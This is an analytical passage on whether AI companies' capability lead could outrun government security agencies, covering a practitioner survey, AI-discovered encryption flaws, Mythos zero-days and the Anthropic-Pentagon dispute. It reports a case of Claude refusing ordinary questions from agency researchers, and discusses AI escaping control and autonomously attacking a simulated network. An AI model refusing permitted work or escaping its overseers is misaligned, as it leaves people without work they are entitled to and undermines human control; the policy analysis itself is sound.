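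In human intelligence work, an undercover officer's false identity has to hold up against everything online about the real person. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data. A more capable model might match old photographs, travel and job histories well enough to expose officers. Recruiting a source is harder to automate, because a foreign official who risks prison by talking will probably still want to deal with a person he trusts.

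Counter-intelligence officers and police need to identify who was responsible for an act. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to make this harder in some ways and easier in others. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same model to write their attack software, its style no longer distinguishes them. But AI can also combine scattered clues and name a culprit sooner than an investigation that takes months. Generous and colleagues worry more that AI will make culprits harder to identify, because an aggressor who doesn't expect to get caught has less reason to hold back. In either case, someone still has to make the arrest and persuade a court, and better AI doesn't give a company the power to do so.

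In war planning, superior AI could compare more options and revise a plan faster than an opponent can react. This speed was also the most common concern among the practitioners surveyed, 62% of whom put decision cycles too fast for human command among their top three concerns about military AI. Some also complained that military data sits in separate systems that cannot exchange it. Even a more capable model cannot plan a unit's supplies without access to that unit's records.

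Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND has given the best-known list of what could go wrong. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd and asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks, could in his view cause five problems:

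- It could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind.
- It could shift the balance of power more broadly, for instance by favouring those who search for military forces over those who hide them.
- It could teach people without expertise to build dangerous weapons.
- It could act on its own, beyond human control.
- The race to build it could make war more likely, even if the rivals misjudged what it could do.

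A lead in AI matters directly for the wonder weapon and the balance of power. The danger from amateurs depends on what ordinary users can get, regardless of how far behind the agencies are, and the danger from AI that acts on its own depends on how well its makers control it. Mitre is also concerned mostly with foreign rivals. He says officials face a challenge because the government is not developing the technology, and he wants them to experiment with it on suitable networks with enough compute. Neither point amounts to saying that a company could overpower the state.

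The main argument on the other side comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption takes longest because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a better model gives its owner little power until many other people have reorganised their work around it. The "replacement doctrine", the third camp described by Amadori and colleagues, similarly holds that AI will take over many human tasks but will not let one actor prevail over all others.

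Mitre partly agrees. He told the senators that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. The disagreement is about whether there are important exceptions, and there seem to be some. A person can use a model to find a flaw in widely used software without anyone else having to reorganise. But running a spy network, policing a country or supplying an army takes thousands of people and years of practice, so the objection that adoption is slow is strong in those cases.

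Slow adoption also affects agencies more than frontier companies. A company can use its new model the day it is finished, while an agency has to wait. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would keep AI from transforming society quickly, but they could leave the agencies further behind the companies.

No public case so far shows AI giving anyone a decisive military advantage. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret and that the national laboratories were working on too small a scale to avoid a surprise. These concerns are a reason to look harder for a breakthrough, but they aren't evidence that anyone has made one.

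### Whether the state can get the AI, or stop it, in time

Lohn argues that governments may keep their lead in offensive hacking even if they cannot build or acquire the best AI. They have the most capable teams and tools, and classified data that could make an ordinary model unusually good at this work. They also have hidden networks from which to launch operations, and only they can legitimately attack a foreign computer. A company would have to build much of this itself and break the law to use it.

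A weaker model can also be good enough, and not only on easy tasks. Lohn notes that a fast model may beat a smarter one when speed decides the contest. Some defences would hold against any model. If engineers have proved mathematically that a program is secure, an attacker has to target something else, such as the hardware the proof relies on. A government with weaker AI could therefore protect some of its most important systems if it had built such defences beforehand.

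Lohn concludes only that governments "may" keep their dominance in offensive cybersecurity. Expertise in breaking into foreign networks would not help a government much against a company that withheld its model or kept quiet about what it could do.

In those cases the state would have to rely on the law. Lohn notes that governments can regulate AI companies or even shut them down. But legal orders take time to draft and defend in court, and progress continues in the meantime. At METR's estimated pace, AI would advance about as much during a six-month dispute as it did per year before October 2025. Even if the state won and got a copy of the model, the company's researchers could already be using the next one.

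An official also has to know what to ask for. In the written answers to the survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad agreement that the government lacks the expertise to check what its suppliers tell it. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how fast the company was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company withheld details partly because they could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but a government that relied on the public report would have underestimated the acceleration.

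A government can act against a company more quickly by force than by law. Police can enter a data centre and a grid operator can cut its power within a day, which makes it hard to argue that a company could simply defy its government. But shutting down an AI does not give the government use of it. A shutdown would take away a tool that government agencies use, and it would do nothing about copies abroad or a foreign rival's model. It also works only if officials know they have a reason to act.

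Building new defences against superior AI can take longest of all. Generous and colleagues cite the Columbia-class submarine, which carries nuclear missiles. Construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI revealed a way to track the submarines, the navy could not replace them in time. Generous and colleagues suggest instead keeping a wide variety of weapons ready, so that no single discovery could disable them all, but they acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

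### Four ways the harm could come about

Refusal, concealment, loss and hostile use are separate routes to harm, and any one would complete the argument. A company could lose its AI if someone steals it or if it escapes the company's control, and hostile use could come from the company or someone inside it.

Refusal, theft and takeover depend on the rest of the argument to different degrees. A company's refusal could hurt an agency even without a capability gap, if the agency had built its work around that one supplier. A stolen model is dangerous if the thief can use it better or sooner than the agencies can respond. A takeover requires the strongest form of the other claims, in which the company's lead is large enough to overcome soldiers, courts and rival companies, and the government fails to notice or react. Evidence that companies refuse government requests is therefore not evidence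 that they could take over the government.

### What national security practitioners think

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the broadest recent evidence of how people in the field see these risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 87% had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of them had served in the Department of Defense.

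Respondents most often named hostile use of AI as a top-three threat to national security (72%), followed by automated disinformation (51%). Weaknesses in the security of AI systems and people gradually handing decisions to AI tied at 39%. Asked where the country's defences against AI threats fall short, 59% chose speed of response, 48% laws and regulations, and 38% coordination between government and companies. These three most common answers all concern institutions, which fits the claim that the state would struggle to act in time.

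The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents evidently think AI could escape control without causing a catastrophe. Of the 56 who estimated the risk of catastrophe and also gave the highest risk they thought society should accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above that limit.

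The evidence on the gap itself comes mainly from written answers. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Others said the government is months behind the state of the art, depends on companies and has no independent means of testing their systems. But some thought officials overestimate AI, and one complained that the companies' models "fail drastically" in national security work today.

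The sample was not representative. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, paid for the project. The percentages are best read as the views of an informed and probably worried group. They are better evidence about how government works, which most respondents have seen from the inside, than about the odds of a catastrophe by 2050.

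### The claim that bears the most weight

Because all four claims must hold, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that the gap lasts, a 50% chance that it then gives a decisive advantage, a 30% chance that the state cannot respond in time, and a 20% chance that someone then refuses, hides, loses or misuses the AI with disastrous results. The overall chance is 2.7%. Someone who trusts the state's powers might change the 30% to 5%, which lowers the result to 0.45%, while someone who thinks governments are very slow might choose 80%, which raises it to 7.2%. Reasonable people differ much less about whether some gap will last, and moving that figure between 60% and 95% changes the result by a factor of only about 1.6.

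The argument therefore depends most on the claim that the state cannot get or stop the AI in time. For the most extreme outcomes, the size of the advantage is nearly as uncertain, since it would have to extend well beyond finding flaws in software. But a government has courts, police, soldiers and money, and a company's lead could bring the state down only if the government used all of these too late. How soon it acts depends largely on what officials know, because they could order a dangerous model shut down within hours, but only if someone had told them it existed.

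## Codebreaking and hacking when companies find the weaknesses first

In the 1970s governments had the best codebreaking methods, and outsiders could only guess how far ahead the agencies were. In December 2026 the NSA warned the operators of secret networks about weaknesses that AI companies had found and reported to it.

### When the agencies were years ahead

Two people who want to write to each other in code normally have to share a key first, and an eavesdropper may intercept it. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ worked out that strangers could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ told the NSA but not the public. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and a year later three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.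 GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997. Public-key cryptography, as the idea is known, now protects most web traffic. GCHQ did little with its lead because hardly anyone in 1973 had a computer to encrypt messages with.

The NSA had a longer lead in attacking codes. In the early 1970s IBM was designing the cipher that became DES, the US government's encryption standard. IBM's researchers discovered a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and learned that the NSA already knew about it. IBM made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994.

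The NSA made DES stronger against clever attacks, but it also made the cipher weaker against brute force by persuading IBM to accept a shorter key of 56 bits. The public took two decades to find this out, and for years people wrongly suspected the agency of planting a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 a machine built by a civil liberties group found the right key in under three days by trying them in turn.

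University research on cryptography grew enormously in the meantime. The agencies had probably lost much of their lead before AI arrived, though outsiders can't measure it because the agencies' work is secret.

### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. These systems handle intelligence, command forces, form part of weapons or hold classified data, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains. The NSA had asked for this move before, but this time it did so because frontier companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use.

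The official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* would not name the companies. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* reports that three days later OpenAI and Anthropic named themselves, confirming a Financial Times report. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product's software cannot remove them, but the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share them. The companies did not disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

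Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. GCHQ, which invented public-key cryptography, was therefore at best fourth to learn of these weaknesses, after two companies and the NSA.

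Officials have not named the affected algorithms, but circumstantial evidence points to elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography with short keys. Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced a move away from P-256, a common 256-bit curve, the day after the warning, according to Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and had been briefed, was more cautious, advising people to assume that systems using either RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable, IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports.

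On the day of its warning, the NSA also signed a calmer statement with two other US agencies, saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement within the government, but also quotes Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, who thinks the two statements are about different risks. The joint statement is about whether anyone can read encrypted traffic now, while the warning is about spies who record traffic today and decrypt it once they can. The NSA says adversaries are already recording it.

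A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a message must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new encryption takes *y* years, and a workable attack is *z* years away. Messages sent just before the switch are in danger if *x* + *y* > *z*. For example, if the switch takes four years and the attack is fifteen years away, a bank transfer that must stay private for a few weeks is safe. But if a message sent just before the switch names a spy who will be at risk for 25 years, an enemy who recorded it could read it for the last 14 of those years. Intelligence services have far more of these long-lived secrets than most people do.

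OpenAI and Anthropic, which know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, are moving up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years out to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain has kept its goal of moving its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

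The companies may be moving faster because they think the danger is closer than the official timetables imply, but part of the reason is surely that their systems are newer and easier to change. IBTimes UK reports that 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum encryption, although the certificates that prove a website's identity still rely on older methods. Much of the remaining work is in internal networks and equipment. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that some devices have cryptographic parts that nobody can update after purchase, and that the NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once. Governments own a great deal of old equipment, so the same mathematical discovery does them more harm than it does a young company.

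### The separate result on lattices

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers about a different kind of encryption. Early coverage often conflated the two; Otto, for instance, links the warning to the papers. An American official and Whitehouse both said that the warning and the papers concern different discoveries.

The papers deal with lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. The US post-quantum standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rely on problems of this type. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack these problems and that the other three support the security of lattice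 systems. An internal version of Claude found the results.

The new attack is "quasi-polynomial", meaning its running time grows much more slowly with key size than an exponential attack's. It can still be slower at the key sizes people use. In an invented example, an old method takes 2^(*n*/4) steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(10(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 1,024, the old method needs 2^256 steps and the new one 2^1000, so the new method is far slower. At *n* = 65,536, the old method needs 2^16384 steps and the new one only 2^2560. The new method is much faster at that size, but nobody would use a key that large, and nobody could carry out 2^2560 steps.

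The real attack has the same problem. Three researchers told NPR that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, said even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest version, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. IBM has an interest in its own algorithms, but a review group of more than 20 cryptographers reached the same conclusion and advised everyone to continue the switch.

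The result still surprised specialists. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular and efficient kind used in both standards, and more confidence in unstructured ones. The review group wants standards bodies to approve more systems based on other mathematics, in case one family fails. The finding is awkward for a government in the middle of an expensive move to structured lattices, but learning it after the move would be much worse.

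Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before it published. According to Mowshowitz, the mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that weeks of secrecy about a harmless result had caused needless panic. The companies consulted the government closely about the weaknesses in current encryption and published nothing technical about them. Both decisions look defensible, but in 2026 the companies had knowledge that the government apparently lacked, whereas in the 1970s the NSA already had the method that it asked a company to keep secret.

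### How the US government decides which weaknesses to keep

Hackers usually find it easier to exploit a mistake in the software around encryption than to break the mathematics. The most valuable mistakes are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. It can't do both for long, because friends and enemies run much of the same software.

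The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a weakness or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers a new weakness submits it to a board of officials from ten departments and agencies. The NSA and the CIA take part, as does the FBI through the Justice Department. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, and how much harm it could do. It weighs these factors against how much intelligence the flaw would bring and whether the agencies could get that intelligence another way. The charter favours disclosure in most cases. If the members can't agree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they decided to keep.

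Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before losing control of the tool it used to do so. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

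The review process also misses some flaws that the government can use but doesn't know enough about to disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

In 2023 the government disclosed 39 weaknesses through the process, ten of which had come before the board in earlier years. It did not publish how many it kept secret.

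### Mythos and the companies' own stock of weaknesses

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days in the weeks before its announcement in April 2026, and software makers had patched fewer than 1% of them by then. According to the company, the model could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla alone patched 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Many of these would have been of little use to a spy, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the government's 39, but it gives some idea of the difference in scale.

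The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

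With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60% would fit the result. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test shows that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network on its own. It is much weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-guarded network, where the first failed attempt might alert the staff.

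Anthropic shares the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they can fix software flaws before attackers find them. *The US NSA is using Anthropic’s Claude Mythos despite supply chain risk* (Paganini, 2026) names partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits for its models. By June about 150 organisations had access, including some European banks and governments.

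Anthropic, a private company, thus decided who would learn of the weaknesses first. It chose software makers and large users, which made sense for defence. The government's board had no say, because its charter covers only government agencies. Officials on the board have to consider how useful a flaw would be to the CIA, but a company has no such duty. It may instead consider its customers, reputation and rivals, and it does not need outside approval for its decision.

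Each repair can also close a hole that an agency was using. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a given stock each year. At that rate, an agency would still have about 75% of its holes to itself after five years. If AI raised the annual rate to 50%, it would have about 3%. The 50% is only an illustration, but it is hard to doubt that AI will raise the rate. The board may decide to keep a flaw that will probably stay secret for years, but the case for disclosure is stronger if a company, a criminal or a foreign service will find it within months, because the flaw then brings less intelligence and carries more danger.

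An agency could partly avoid this problem by looking for weaknesses where others don't. Glasswing's partners mostly examine widely used software. The NSA can use the same model to search a foreign army's custom-built network, which those partners don't examine.

Governments also depend on popular software. A company that finds a flaw in a common operating system has therefore found a flaw in many government computers, without needing access to them. Until an agency installs a patch, anyone with the list of flaws knows ways into its computers that its own security staff don't. Anthropic showed no sign of wanting to use its list to break into government systems, but the list would be valuable to a thief.

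### The NSA becomes a user

The NSA was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations with access to Mythos, despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. According to Curry, the agency first used the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's. In June 2026 he reported, citing a Financial Times story, that the NSA was exploring offensive uses, and that Anthropic engineers were showing its officials how to use the model and building custom applications with them. It was unclear whether the agency had used it in live operations.

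By August the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, current and former officials told the New York Times. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to repair the Pentagon's systems, according to the article's reprint in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They had a motive to stress this, since they were defending an exception to the ban, but the country's main codebreaking agency was still telling its own department that a commercial product had become hard to replace.

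The help from Anthropic's engineers is further evidence of that. Agencies often take advice from a supplier about its product, but here the product does part of the NSA's central work. Parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Defense One (2026) reports that the dispute has since ended and the restrictions have been lifted. The NSA had made no mistake and could not have fixed the problem itself.

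### Criminals with similar tools

Unlike intelligence agencies, which can choose their targets, the police have to deal with whatever criminals do. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk, in a statement that the NSA also published. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said November had brought more cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He did not explain how officials had counted them, but if his comparison is right, November had more than six times the monthly average for that period.

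These attacks did not need anything like Mythos. In mid-November, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) described various attackers using AI agents to break into systems. The agents work quickly and on a large scale, but the weaknesses they find are simple and well understood. Whitehouse called this "the new normal" and worried mainly that organisations without strong discipline would be overwhelmed. The same month, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed cheap technology that had left old weaknesses in place.

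The main problem for the police is the number of cases. In 2024, before the surge, the FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints, roughly 2,350 a day, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. If a police force could properly investigate one attack in ten and attacks rose sixfold, it could investigate only one in sixty unless it worked faster or hired more people. AI can speed up some of the work, such as matching complaints that describe the same gang, but police still need judges to sign warrants and foreign governments to hand over suspects.

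A better model would therefore help the FBI less than it helps the NSA. Criminals who exploit old, known flaws don't have a meaningful AI advantage over the state, and the remedy is largely to install updates. This could change if models as good as Mythos became easy to get, because Anthropic says that Mythos lets people without expertise build sophisticated attacks. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the encryption weaknesses and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

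The FBI also has an interest in leaving some flaws unrepaired, because its investigators sometimes need a hidden flaw to open a suspect's phone. The repairs that protect the public from thieves remove such flaws.

### How far the companies have really overtaken the agencies

The companies appear to be ahead at finding weaknesses. Using a weakness against a foreign state takes more than knowing it.

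Unlike the companies, the NSA has intercepted messages and the legal authority to break into foreign networks. A weakness in encryption may therefore be worth more to the agency than to the company that found it.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA knew of an expensive attack on 256-bit elliptic curves long before the December discovery, stayed silent while it was useful, and gave up the secret when AI could reproduce it. In 2015 the agency published a new list of approved algorithms that left out those curves and kept a larger one. The December warning still allows operators who can't switch at once to use the strongest algorithms from that list.

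The history of DES makes this theory less far-fetched, since the NSA has steered people towards safer designs before without saying why. But choosing a larger curve is also an ordinary precaution. It has few drawbacks and gives a margin of safety against attacks nobody has thought of yet, including ones that affect only smaller keys. Whitehouse said the discovery is new, although he was relying on what the Americans had shared. The theory is possible, but there is little public evidence for it.

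Even if Wang is right, the NSA has lost an advantage, because a secret method is most useful while no one else has it, and two companies found these weaknesses within months of each other. The NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from the public for at least sixteen years. A similar secret seems unlikely to last that long now, though the two finds are weaker evidence of this than unrelated ones would be, since the companies used similar models and were both deliberately testing for such flaws.

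For now, the harm is limited mainly because the companies told the government early. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption. The NSA may have more influence over the companies than its contracts suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a hidden effort by the agency that in some ways resembles a regulatory regime.

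All of this works only with companies the American government can talk to. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer they cite, argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the leading Chinese companies are a few months behind, one of them could find the same weaknesses in 2027, and it would presumably tell Beijing first.

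## Dependence on a supplier that can refuse

The companies that found the encryption weaknesses chose to tell the government. An agency that uses a company's AI without controlling it always depends on such choices, however good the AI is.

A supplier can refuse to sell its model, or sell it on condition that the agency not use it for certain tasks. It can withdraw the model during an operation, or change how the model behaves without telling anyone. Even if the supplier does none of this, the agency faces what economists call lock-in. Switching suppliers is expensive because technicians must install and test another model, contractors must rebuild products that include the old one, and staff must learn which instructions work on the new one.

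A supplier's control over a model depends on where the model runs. Most businesses send their questions to a model on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can cut them off or swap the model within minutes. It can't do that to a copy on an agency's classified network. But the agency will want a newer model within months, and the supplier decides how to train it and whether to deliver it.

### Why a lead gives a supplier bargaining power

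Suppose the best model is worth *V*₁ to an agency over the next year, the best rival model is worth *V*₂, and switching costs *S*. The agency does better by accepting the leading company's terms as long as they cost it less than *V*₁ − *V*₂ + *S*. If the models are worth $500 million and $450 million and switching costs $30 million, the agency should accept terms that cost it up to $80 million. If the rival falls behind and its model is worth only $200 million, that limit rises to $330 million. If the rival catches up completely, the limit falls to the $30 million cost of switching. The comparison works with any measure of value, which matters because nobody can really put a price on a missed warning of an attack.

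A supplier's lead is also temporary. If a rival is two months behind, the agency can get an equally good model from that rival in two months. If the agency then needs six months to install and test the new model, lock-in harms it more than the supplier's lead does.

The company also weighs what it would lose if the government stopped being a customer. Anthropic's defence contract was tiny compared with its other sales, so the company could afford to lose it. To put real pressure on Anthropic, the government had to threaten its other business.

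### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she relied largely on facts that neither side contested.

Anthropic had already passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work when it signed its two-year defence contract in July 2025. Its terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

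That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

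According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael took this as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and the district court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use of Claude.

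On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to serve national defence. It is hard to justify both threats, since a company that is too dangerous to use is unlikely to be essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

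Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and his department then set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products from all its systems. These included Maven, which had grown since 2017 into a system for choosing targets and reportedly ran on Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using Claude to support the war. The obvious explanation is lock-in, since the department needed months to stop using a supplier it had just called a threat. In November Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", which implies that Claude has been removed from Maven too.

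Hegseth's order to contractors covered even business unrelated to the military, which government lawyers later conceded no statute allowed. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its defence contract. The department also sent some contractors narrower instructions to remove Anthropic's products from what they deliver to the military. The law firm Steptoe expects the department to press these instructions harder (*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

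In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. In April the company announced Mythos, and within two weeks senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it, while the NSA began using it. Anthropic had not dropped its limits, but it now had something its rivals apparently lacked. The change fits the bargaining argument, but it is only one case and had other causes. Different officials were involved, and a court had blocked Trump's order in late March.

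### Why two courts disagreed

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that this didn't describe Anthropic, because the law is about covert acts and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Hegseth had announced his decision. She concluded that officials had acted to punish the company for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment.

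The government also backed away from a factual claim. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a copy of Claude once the department has installed it, and nobody rebutted this. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the intentions didn't matter. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department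 can't rely forever on models that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas also noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

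Because the laws differ, both rulings can stand, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree more about motive. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while the majority found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. They also weighed the same evidence differently. Steptoe reports that the majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin describes what seems to be the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals show that a company's training choices can interfere with government work. They are poor evidence that Anthropic would interfere on purpose, but under the majority's reading the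 government doesn't have to prove purpose.

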